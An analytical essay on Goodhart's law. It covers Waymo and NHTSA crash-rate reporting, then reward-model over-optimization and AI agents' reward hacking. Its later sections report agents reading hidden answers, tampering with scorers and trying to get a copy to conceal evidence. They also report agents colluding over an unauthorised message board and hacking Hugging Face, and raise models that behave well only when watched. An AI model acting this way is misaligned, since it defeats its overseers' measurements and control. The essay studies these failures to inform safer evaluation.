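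Over Waymo's mileage, human drivers would have had 169 rear-end injury crashes, so they would have hit the vehicle ahead and been hit from behind about 85 times each. Waymo's cars had 88. If Jang's ratio applies to these crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead about 10 times and were hit from behind about 78 times. By this rough estimate, other drivers hit Waymo's cars about as often as they would have hit human-driven cars, and nearly all of the improvement came from Waymo's cars hitting the vehicle ahead less often.

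Empty cars complicate the comparison further. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars in crashes were carrying nobody, so they had no occupants to injure. Among crashes serious enough to compare, somebody was hurt in 28% of those with automated cars and 66% of those with human drivers. Counting only occupied automated cars raises the automated figure to 44%, so occupancy accounts for about 42% of the gap.

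Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good answer if the goal is to drive a mile without hurting anyone, but if the goal is to carry a passenger a mile, the empty miles don't belong in the denominator. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, counting only miles with a passenger would double its injury crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, which is still 64% below the human benchmark.

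Cheap taxis may also increase the amount of driving. Waymo uses the wrong calculation when it argues that traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes. With an injury crash rate 82% lower than that of human drivers, Waymo could drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. But a taxi trip that replaces a train journey, or that nobody would otherwise have made, adds some risk from the first mile.

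Waymo's crash rate leaves out traffic jams and crashes that its car may have contributed to without touching anything. It excludes those crashes because police records of human drivers' crashes don't count such vehicles either. Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says safety dashboards can serve as public relations material that plays down jams and unusual failures. The crash rate *held* against the causal variant as a measure of injuries per mile driven, but it is a weaker guide to whether the service makes a city safer.

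### The federal reporting order

The American comparisons largely use crash reports collected under a Standing General Order that NHTSA issued in 2021. The order requires manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and some involving driver-assistance systems, which a human has to supervise.

NHTSA counts an automated system as in use if it was active at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Without this window, a crash would be attributed to the human driver when the system had handed over control one second before impact. The window can also wrongly attribute a crash to the system, for example when a person takes over, drives badly for 20 seconds and hits something.

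NHTSA has amended the order several times. In 2023 it revised the definition of "engaged" and introduced five-day reports for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023). It made the larger change in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. The agency's chief counsel said the aim was to let companies "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process" (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025). NHTSA still described this version as current in a 2026 filing.

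Companies previously had to report any property damage by an automated vehicle. Waymo (2025) explains that a crash without injuries must now be reported only if the damage exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something. For example, Waymo must report a crash that causes $500 of damage if its car backs into a van, but not if the van backs into its car. No human crash record follows this rule, so Waymo stopped comparing its rate of minor crashes with a human benchmark.

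The amendment also removed the street address and postcode from the form, which makes it harder for outside researchers to match each crash with the crash rate of human drivers in the district where it happened.

Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold other details as confidential business information. In 2025, Tesla asked a federal judge to reject the Washington Post's request for details of crashes involving its driver-assistance systems. Deciding whether a crash was serious enough to compare with human drivers' crashes requires a description of what happened, so withholding it weakens the measure even when the company has reported every crash.

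### What companies choose to publish

The adversarial variant has already produced one clear failure. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' taxi company. The driverless car hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. The crash still appeared in the count, but Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, which was the automated driver's worst mistake. The company later admitted to filing a false report and paid penalties.

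The order doesn't require companies to report their mileage, so they can withhold a crash rate without hiding any crashes. Only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox, another taxi company, but couldn't calculate a rate for either. A company with a bad rate has a reason to keep its mileage private, so Waymo's results may be better than the industry's as a whole.

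Even a search filter that seems neutral can return almost only one company's crashes. Jang notes that Waymo lists the driver of a driverless car as "None", while Cruise used "Remote". A researcher who searches the crashes of 2021–2024 for "None" gets 455 that involve Waymo and one that doesn't.

In June 2025 Waymo also removed police-reported crashes from its main page, though it kept them in the files that researchers can download. Waymo explained that California police don't record many crashes that cause only property damage, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are. The reason is plausible, but the change also removed a less flattering figure. IIHS later found that Waymo had an advantage of only 35% on police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, where Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes.

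Waymo publishes the federal report number of every crash in its comparison, which limits how far it could exaggerate its safety because outsiders can look for missing crashes. So far, its crash rate has *held* as a measure of injuries per mile under adversarial pressure. The other companies have no published rate to judge. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's announcement that the present data system "isn’t good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

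### The software and the crash record

The agents in all these examples are companies. The driving software doesn't file the reports, choose the benchmark or decide which mileage to publish, and Waymo doesn't train it on the federal crash record. Waymo calls its crash rates "retrospective validation" and uses separate tests to decide whether a new version is ready for the road.

Engineers study crashes and correct the faults they find, so crash rates influence the software indirectly. But the software can change the crash count only by driving differently, so its good record is not evidence about AI systems that can alter their own scoring.

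## Would more powerful search break measures that human institutions could not?

A health ministry might compare a hundred hospitals, and a city council might compare a dozen traffic plans, but a computer program can score millions of plans and keep the best. The larger search alone could break a measure, even if the program has no aims of its own and never alters the scoring, because regressional, extremal and causal failures can occur without an adversary.

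### More options, more lucky errors

Suppose all options are equally good and each score contains a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. Anyone who picks the option with the highest score then picks the one with the largest error. On average, that error is 1.5 with 10 options, 2.5 with 100, 3.2 with 1,000 and 4.9 with a million. A program that searches a million options therefore overestimates the option it picks by only about twice as much as a ministry that searches a hundred.

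If the options differ in quality, more search also finds better ones. When goal and error vary equally, the best-scoring of 100 options has an expected goal value of 1.8, and the best-scoring of a million has 3.4. The disappointment and the benefit both nearly double, so this kind of error is not a reason to search less.

Death counts are also protected because they can't fall below zero. If a surgeon would lose 7.5 patients on average, luck can lower the count by at most 7.5 deaths, however many surgeons a patient compares.

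### Errors with heavy tails

All this depends on large errors being extremely rare. A normal error exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws and practically never exceeds 10. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if extreme values are much more common than that. In a *power law*, for instance, the chance of an error above x might be 1/x³, so that one error in a thousand exceeds 10. The expected largest errors are then very different:

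| Options | Largest normal error | Largest power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 135 |

The standard deviations are similar (1 and 0.87), so the usual measure of spread gives little warning of the difference.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calculates how such errors affect the goal. In one case, goal values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors follow a power law. As selection gets stricter, the average goal value of the selected options first rises, then falls back to the average for a random choice.

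To see why, suppose only scores above 10 pass. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, and a worthless one needs at least 10. Under a power law, the larger an error has to be, the further it tends to overshoot. With the exponent in their main example, passing options worth 1 score 16 on average and passing worthless ones score 16.7, so the worst options tend to get the highest scores. At a threshold of 1,000, the better option needs an error of 999 instead of 1,000, which hardly improves its chance of passing, so selection no longer favours it.

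El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on how selective to be when a measure's errors follow a power law. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, it is unwise to select more narrowly than about the top half. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. A ministry that rewarded only the best of a hundred hospitals would be far past the limit if luck in death counts followed a power law. But that luck follows a Poisson distribution, which has a light tail, so this limit does not apply.

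The failure can also start much later. In another of their examples, the goal also follows a power law, and its correlation with the measure is above 0.9999. Stricter selection becomes harmful only at about one option in four million. A program that compares a billion options would reach that point, but an institution that compares a few hundred never would.

These results assume that errors are independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and distinguishes four outcomes. With *no Goodhart* effect, the measure stays informative among the top scorers and the goal reaches its maximum. In the *benign* case, the correlation between measure and goal among top scorers fades to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the *weak* case, the goal stays below its maximum, and in the *strong* case it falls to its minimum.

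They found that normally distributed errors are benign even when they depend on the goal, provided that the goal varies more than the errors do. In their strong case, the errors follow a power law and are largest where the goal is lowest. In one version, doubling the required score cuts the expected goal value to a quarter. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the errors have a lighter power-law tail. The outcome therefore depends on which options have the large errors as well as on how large the errors get.

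It is unclear which kind of error AI systems will face. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined the scores that two publicly available reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the evidence suggested light tails, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors because heavy tails are common in the real world.

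*Take Goodhart Seriously* goes further and treats the strong case as a plausible default for general-purpose AI. It argues that human preferences are so complicated that errors can grow in any of the many respects a measure leaves out. This seems too confident, because the theorems cover particular distributions, and not knowing how heavy a tail is doesn't show that it is heavy. But we don't know how heavy it is, and finding out is hard, because observing an error that affects one option in a million requires checking about a million options against the goal itself.

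### Past the turning point

Extremal failure depends more directly on the number of options. Simple numbers added to Garrabrant's circle example show the effect. Suppose score and goal each have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and no option can lie more than 5 from the centre. Without the circle, options with score x would have an average goal value of 0.8x. Inside it, the goal can't exceed √(25 − x²). At a score of 3, that limit is 4, well above the predicted average of 2.4, but at a score of 4 the limit drops to 3, below the predicted 3.2.

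| Score | Share of options that exceed it | Average goal value at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1 in 100 | 1.9 |
| 3.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 3.7 | 1 in 20,000 | 2.7 |
| 4.5 | 1 in 100 million | 2.0 |
| 5 | none | 0 |

More search improves a ministry's results only up to about 20,000 options. After that the results get worse, and the best-scoring of 100 million options is only about as good as the best-scoring of a hundred. A ministry that searched a hundred options and then a thousand would see its results improve, and might reasonably conclude that more search helps. The first thousand options would give hardly any hint of the later decline, because among them the relationship between score and results is almost exactly a straight line.

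If survival is the only goal, a death count avoids this decline because it cannot fall below zero. But if people also want to travel, a program that compared complete traffic policies could directly choose one that keeps everyone off the road.

### What reward models have shown

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall in language models. They needed more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its labels. The large model's score was the goal and a small model's score the measure.

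They then optimized language models of the GPT-3 family against the small reward models in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement learning* repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. To express how much optimization had taken place, they used the *KL divergence*, which describes how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. Writing d for its square root, they found that the true reward followed these curves:

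best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α describes the early benefit of optimization, and β describes how quickly that benefit disappears. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the true reward would peak when the best of about 1,400 answers was chosen, and the gain would be gone at about 200 billion answers. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at 37% of the distance at which it returns to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

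They attributed the fall in true reward mainly to extremal failure. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They linked α to regressional failure and expected causal failure to look much the same in their data. They didn't expect adversarial failure, because they thought their models were too weak for it.

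Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one didn't find the flaws in a reward model sooner. The gap between measure and goal was almost the same for both, and the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger model gained less from optimization, but it had started from a higher level.

Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and later results are mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews one finding that a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized less than one with 1 billion, and another that more capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards.

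Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that the effect of using a larger model depended on the type of judge. They trained language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories that a judge model would prefer. A separate 32-billion-parameter model, trained on Reddit votes, scored the stories as a proxy for human readers. When the judge reasoned before giving a verdict, the largest model's stories were best around step 130 of about 460 and then got worse. The next largest model peaked around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger models did better.

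The reasoning judges agreed with the stand-in for readers about human-written stories more often than the other judges did, yet they trained the worse writer in seven of eight comparisons. A judge's accuracy on such stories was evidently a poor guide to how well it would hold up under optimization, though the researchers had also trained the two kinds of judge differently.

The stand-in for readers is also a measure, and it may have failed too. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only writer's best stage began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the verdict-only writer's story in 42, barely more than the 40 expected by chance.

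Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the safe amount of search to the amount of human feedback. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence. Beyond the point where K matches ln M, further optimization brings no benefit and may do harm. For best-of-n sampling, K is close to ln n − 1, so the number of answers that a program can usefully search grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. A program that searches a thousand times as many answers needs about a thousand times as much feedback.

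In the simplest version of the formula, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the achievable gain by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, and the gain depended on the number of comparisons much as predicted. The theory assumes that the true rewards are normally distributed, so it doesn't cover heavy-tailed ones.

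Larger models therefore don't always break their measures sooner. A measure seems to fail when optimization goes beyond what the judge has learned to assess, which can happen with a model of any size. All these experiments used models much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so they are weak evidence about what those systems would do.

### Do capable systems make fewer causal mistakes?

Manheim (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, considers causal failure harder to avoid than regressional and extremal failure. The latter two come from optimizing too much, so a cautious designer can limit the optimization or check the results before moving into unfamiliar conditions. Caution helps less against a mistake about causes. His example is a government that kills crop-eating birds without realising that the birds also eat insect pests. Officials who wanted to limit side effects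 would estimate them using the same mistaken beliefs about the farm and conclude that killing birds was safe.

Manheim also doubts that intelligence solves the problem, since working out causes takes a lot of computation and data. Even randomized trials can miss effects that appear only when policies are combined. Testing every combination of 10 policies takes 1,024 groups, and 20 policies take more than a million. He expects mistakes about causes to appear after AI systems start acting freely in complex environments, because test environments are usually simple and well understood.

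Garrabrant was less worried. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, he wrote that he couldn't think of a good example of an AI making causal errors, and that a system in a position to make them could easily avoid them. One of Manheim's readers similarly argued that a well-designed system would know when it was unsure about causes and act conservatively. Manheim conceded that AI might learn to recognise these cases and take extra care, but he thought a system could fail if its power grew faster than its understanding of causes.

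A system that had read everything cardiologists knew in 1987 might well have recommended the heart drugs tested in the CAST trial. Better reasoning might have made it more doubtful, but only a large trial could settle the question. A capable system could design that trial well and insist on running it, but it would still have to wait for enough deaths to compare the drugs with placebo.

Such a system would probably make fewer causal mistakes per decision than officials do, but it might also make many more decisions. If it were wrong a tenth as often but made a hundred times as many decisions, it would make ten times as many mistakes.

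El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a case where search makes a causal mistake worse. A program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift toward whatever the program has already shown. The measure underestimates this drift because it gives the user's original taste as much weight as 50 past recommendations, when the true figure is 5. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version for the user had a goal value of 56,539, but the version that scored highest on the measure had a goal value of 986, less than 2% of that.

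The simulation exaggerates the loss by rewarding near-perfect matches enormously, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider it compelling evidence about real systems. But it shows why good average agreement can be misleading when a program changes the people it serves. Someone who tried a few versions at random would probably have found the measure quite reliable.

### Dantzig's vinegar

People have used computers to optimize imperfect measures since the 1950s, usually without disaster. The American mathematician George Dantzig, a pioneer of such methods, once used a computer to plan a diet that would keep him as full as possible on limited calories. He measured fullness by the weight of the food minus the water in it. The first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar, because his data listed vinegar as containing no water. Dantzig noticed the problem and removed vinegar. The next diet included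 200 bouillon cubes a day, so he limited those too.

This was a harmless extremal failure. A sceptic can reasonably say that more powerful search will work the same way. The program will find an absurd optimum, someone will notice and correct the measure, and the next answer will be better.

But Dantzig could correct the diet because he read it before he ate anything. An AI system that also ordered the food would have bought the vinegar before he saw the mistake. The more people let such systems act without approval, the less they can rely on spotting absurd plans in advance. They can still require approval for large or unusual actions, but they then lose some of the speed that made the system attractive.

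Vinegar is also an unusually obvious error. Suppose that one plan in a thousand exploits a flaw in the measure and thereby outscores every sound plan. A reviewer works down the list from the highest score and accepts the first plan that looks sound to him. He recognises 99% of flawed plans. If the program has searched 10,000 plans, about 10 are flawed, and he has a 90% chance of rejecting them all. If it has searched a million, about 1,000 are flawed, and his chance is about one in 23,000. His judgement is no worse, but the larger search gives him many more chances to make a mistake.

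The calculation is too pessimistic if reviewers learn. Dantzig's limit on bouillon cubes ruled out every diet that relied on them, and a reviewer who understood a flaw could likewise remove hundreds of plans at once. This works if the flaws are few and of recognisable kinds, but badly if each flawed plan is wrong in its own way or the harm takes years to appear. The precedent is therefore reassuring about errors people can see in a plan, but much less so about errors like the one in CAST, which experienced doctors missed.

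### Limits on search

Institutions rarely reached extremes because they moved slowly, considered few options and faced public opposition. AI developers can impose similar limits on purpose.

*Early stopping* ends the optimization while the measure is still reliable. Gao and colleagues could see where the true reward peaked because they had the large reward model, but a developer with only the small model would just see its score keep rising. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can tell in advance where the measure will stop being reliable, so developers should leave a safety margin, either by stopping early or by restricting what the model can represent.

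Helsinki could check real outcomes between changes to its speed limits. Similar pauses would reduce the guesswork in setting the margin. Pausing helps only if harm appears soon enough and can be reversed.

*Regularization* penalizes the system for moving too far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early and gave no better true reward at a given divergence. Too strong a penalty also makes the results worse. Raychev and colleagues tried five penalty strengths with one judge that gave only verdicts. Their stand-in for readers rated the stories produced under the weakest penalty highest, with a peak rating of 1,122 compared with 357 under the strongest.

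With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty may not help at all. Kwa and colleagues prove that a system can then reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence while doing no better on the goal than before. Suppose one answer in a billion gets a mistaken score of a million. A system that gives such an answer one time in 10,000 raises its average score by 100, but its KL divergence is only about 0.001, compared with 1.4 for picking the best of ten answers. The other 9,999 answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this.

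Garrabrant recommends a third limit, *quantilization*, to guard against extremal failure. The system picks at random from, say, the top 1% of ordinary options instead of taking the best-scoring one. In the circle example, the goal value then averages about 2.1, however many options the program examines. That average is below the peak of 2.7, but it never collapses to zero.

Quantilization also limits the risk of rare disasters. If one ordinary option in a million is disastrous, a system that picks at random from the top 1% has at most a one in 10,000 chance of picking a disaster. A program that took the best of ten million options would almost certainly pick one if disasters scored highest. But the risk accumulates, and after 10,000 decisions a quantilizing system could have a 63% chance of having caused at least one disaster. The options also have to come from a reasonably safe source, such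 as plans that people might have proposed themselves.

Developers can also correct the measure as they go by collecting new human judgements and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the optimization into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd ln k to the true reward, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. In their calculation, the regressional part of the loss stays the same. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows over-optimization with diminishing gains.

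None of these limits corrects a mistaken belief about causes. A government that killed only a tenth of the birds would do less damage and might learn from the result, but its estimate of the side effects would still be wrong.

The limits on how far institutions could search also held without anyone maintaining them. A city council can't compare a million traffic plans even if it wants to. AI developers choose how far to search and how strong a penalty to apply, and they can search further or weaken the penalty when a higher score is worth money.

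## Would capable AI work against the measurement itself?

Waymo's driving software can't alter the crash record, but many AI systems work on the same computers that score them. An *AI agent*, a language model that can run programs and edit files, may be able to raise its score by changing the scoring program or finding the answers instead of doing the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, a term for any case where an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

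### Three names for one act

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to speed up its website and judges the work by the recorded loading time. The agent changes the recording program so that it reports half the true time. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, this could be any of three failures, depending on how the agent relates to the people who use the score.

The agent may be just a tool carrying out a manager's careless order to lower the figure. In that case, the manager is the regulator and has manipulated his own metric, so the failure is causal, and he can fix it by giving a better order.

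If developers trained the agent by rewarding low recorded times, the failure is a cobra effect. Better instructions may not be enough to fix it, because training has reinforced whatever lowered the recorded times, including tampering with the clock. The developers need to put the clock where the agent can't alter it and stop rewarding false times.

The agent may also have an aim of its own, such as wider access to the company's computers, that good scores help it reach. This is adversarial misalignment. Moving the clock would make the times accurate, but the agent might then speed up the website honestly until it had the access it wanted. The company would have to limit what the agent can do and judge its aims by something other than its scores.

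The second case can turn into the third, because training an AI system on a reward also shapes what it pursues. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which developers trained agents in deliberately vulnerable environments. In later simulations, the agents attacked other organisations' systems to get higher rewards. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes the related danger that a model trained by reinforcement learning will, without being told to, exploit gaps in real regulations because doing so raises its reward.

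*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator, not of the agents. This view is useful to the company with the website if its agent is a tool or a product of bad rewards, because a better evaluator would then solve the problem. It doesn't cover an agent with its own aims, whose scores may be perfectly accurate.

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) sort agents' hacks by the four variants but define the variants differently. They call a failure extremal if optimization past some threshold makes results worse for the goal, causal if the measure and the goal share a cause that optimizing the measure doesn't change, and adversarial if an optimizer actively exploits the gap between the measure and the goal. So they classify faking output as extremal, following a rule's wording while violating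 its intent as causal, and reading the checking program to extract the expected answers as adversarial.

By the original definitions, all three are adversarial, because an agent other than the regulator caused the failure, and most of them took a causal route. Garrabrant's advice for extremal failure is to stop at more ordinary scores, but an agent that fakes its output can fake an ordinary score as easily as a record one. The researchers who collected the recordings that Belenky and colleagues studied had told the agents to hack, so the recordings show what agents can do on request and are weaker evidence about what agents do unasked.

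### Cars don't try to pass their tests

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky wishes AI safety research were like car safety research. Crash tests and drives on quiet roads give engineers a fairly good idea of what will happen in traffic. If they miss a fault, a handful of people have accidents and the company recalls the car.

An intelligent system is harder to test because it may behave well only when somebody is watching. Karnofsky calls this the "Lance Armstrong problem", after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while officials were catching his rivals doping. Investigators found only years later that he had run a sophisticated doping operation.

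Suppose developers find that their AI systems sometimes deceive people, change the training, and then find fewer cases. Karnofsky offers three explanations. The systems may have become more honest, they may have become better at deceiving, or they may now deceive people only when they are unlikely to be caught. He points out that the third could be useful, since frequent audits would then keep the systems honest most of the time. But audits work only while people are in charge. No test can safely show what a system would do once it had a real chance to take power from its testers, a difficulty Karnofsky calls the "King Lear problem".

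Carmakers, unlike cars, try to pass the tests, and some strengthened only the side of the car that crash testers hit. Karnofsky himself describes how Volkswagen programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, so the cars released up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. Regulators have therefore had to measure cars against intelligent opponents, and they eventually caught Volkswagen. Karnofsky guesses that they did so by testing cars on the road and working out what the software did.

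He doubts that either method would work for an AI system with a chance to seize power, because nobody should run that road test and perhaps nobody could read the software. His doubt seems right for a disaster that could happen only once, but it is less convincing for everyday cheating, since a company can compare the loading times an agent reports with those its customers experience.

### What tests of AI agents have found

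In 2022, Gao and colleagues warned that later systems, unlike theirs, might be able to manipulate a measure, and that the smooth curves they had found might then no longer hold. Researchers have since measured such behaviour directly. They usually call it cheating, which describes what an agent does and leaves open whether it has anything like a human intention.

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But the two Claude models solved more than 86% of the tasks, so they seldom had much to gain from a shortcut. Roth, Samanta and colleagues' *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on games and found that most of them hacked more often as the games got harder. Instructions to obey the rules reduced the hacking but didn't end it. Agents that could remember earlier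 games tended to keep hacking once they had started.

Phan and colleagues deliberately made their tasks hard and planted opportunities to cheat. In one task, an agent has to work out where a photograph was taken from what it shows, as part of a tournament. The image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. An agent counts as cheating if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices the clue. Across ten kinds of task, the overall cheating score ran from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Most of these agents behaved like a student who finds the answer key, which is milder than altering a death certificate but makes the task score just as misleading.

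The percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases with Meta's own tool-use software and in 97% with a general-purpose version. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when one sentence of the instructions was changed so that the agent was no longer asked to beat the best chess programs. A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting, much as the death rate for a surgeon's operations depends on the patients.

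The evidence that more capable models cheat more is mixed. Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, discovered fewer of the planted clues than three newer ones and were less likely to act on those they discovered. But the pattern has large exceptions. GPT-5 cheated in 95% of the creative writing tasks, while the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 35%. Claude Opus 5 averaged 49% across the nine kinds of tool-use task, and its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged 11%.

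That last improvement raises Karnofsky's question of whether Anthropic trained a more honest model or one that is better at recognising a trap. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted. They also found that agents cheated no less in runs where they said they suspected a test of their honesty. This is some evidence against the explanation that the model got better at recognising traps, though it covers only suspicions that the agents stated.

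The most reassuring figures come from *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026). *OWE-Bench* gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, eight times each, and found attempts to cheat in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3%. Only eight of the 38 earned any points. No attempt to tamper with the scoring raised a score, because the scoring program ran on a separate system with its own clean copy of the checking code. Language models read every trial and people then checked each attempt included in the total, so the total could be too low if the models missed some.

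Cole and colleagues' 1.3% is compatible with Phan and colleagues' much higher rates because the two studies had different designs. Phan and colleagues deliberately left answers accessible to see which models would use them, whereas Cole and colleagues tried to remove every such opportunity in advance. Phan and colleagues' approach reveals more about models' willingness to cheat, while Cole and colleagues' approach does more to prevent cheating.

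### One model, three scores

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had more trouble with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out, such as accessing hidden information about the tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

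The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | |

For example, suppose the model tries ten tasks of the same length. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the four attempts are discarded. Tasks of that length would be beyond its time horizon, within it, or exactly at it, respectively. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide.

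METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, so the time horizon was *damaged* as a measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, probably understates the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success measures a different skill. METR instead relied on OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

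METR found it reassuring that the cheating was so overt, because monitoring that caught it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic pursuit of power. METR might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to evade detection. It had some grounds for this worry, because the incidents that OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

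The reasoning is sound, but it makes the evidence hard to use, because less cheating may be as bad a sign as more. To tell whether a model is honest or just careful not to get caught, METR would need evidence from inside OpenAI, which it says a normal pre-release evaluation can't provide. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on its private information, although METR says the company's review didn't change any conclusions.

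In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went much further during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, although each was supposed to be working in an isolated environment. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the evaluation, and they then worked together for days to get its scorer to accept cheating.

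This is the clearest evidence so far that AI agents will work together at length against a measurement, but it comes from one incident and a short investigation. OpenAI had also reduced the agents' safeguards for the evaluation, so agents with the usual safeguards might not go so far.

All these cases look most like the cobra effect. Developers train agents to get high scores, testers then ask for high scores, and the agents look for ways to get them that the testers overlooked. Phan and colleagues describe a case from training, in which Anthropic rolled back a run after agents learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. It is still extrapolation to say that today's agents have lasting aims of their own and get good scores to serve them.

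### How AI agents differ from officials and surgeons

Chinese officials and New York surgeons could game death counts because they had access to the records or could choose patients. An AI agent may have more access than they did if it can edit the files that hold its score. But developers decide how much access to give it when they build the test, and Cole and colleagues' results show that they can withhold it. New York, by contrast, couldn't easily stop surgeons from examining their own patients.

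AI agents are clearly faster than human officials. Chinese officials adjusted their reports about once a year, whereas the agents in the July incident found their first cheat within four hours. If people check an agent's results once a month, it can do a great deal of damage between checks.

The number of attempts matters most during training. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in 10,000 finds a way to falsify a score. An official who files one report a year will probably never find it. A system that makes a million attempts in training will find it about 100 times, and reinforcement learning makes the system more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Officials also learn tricks from one another, but much more slowly.

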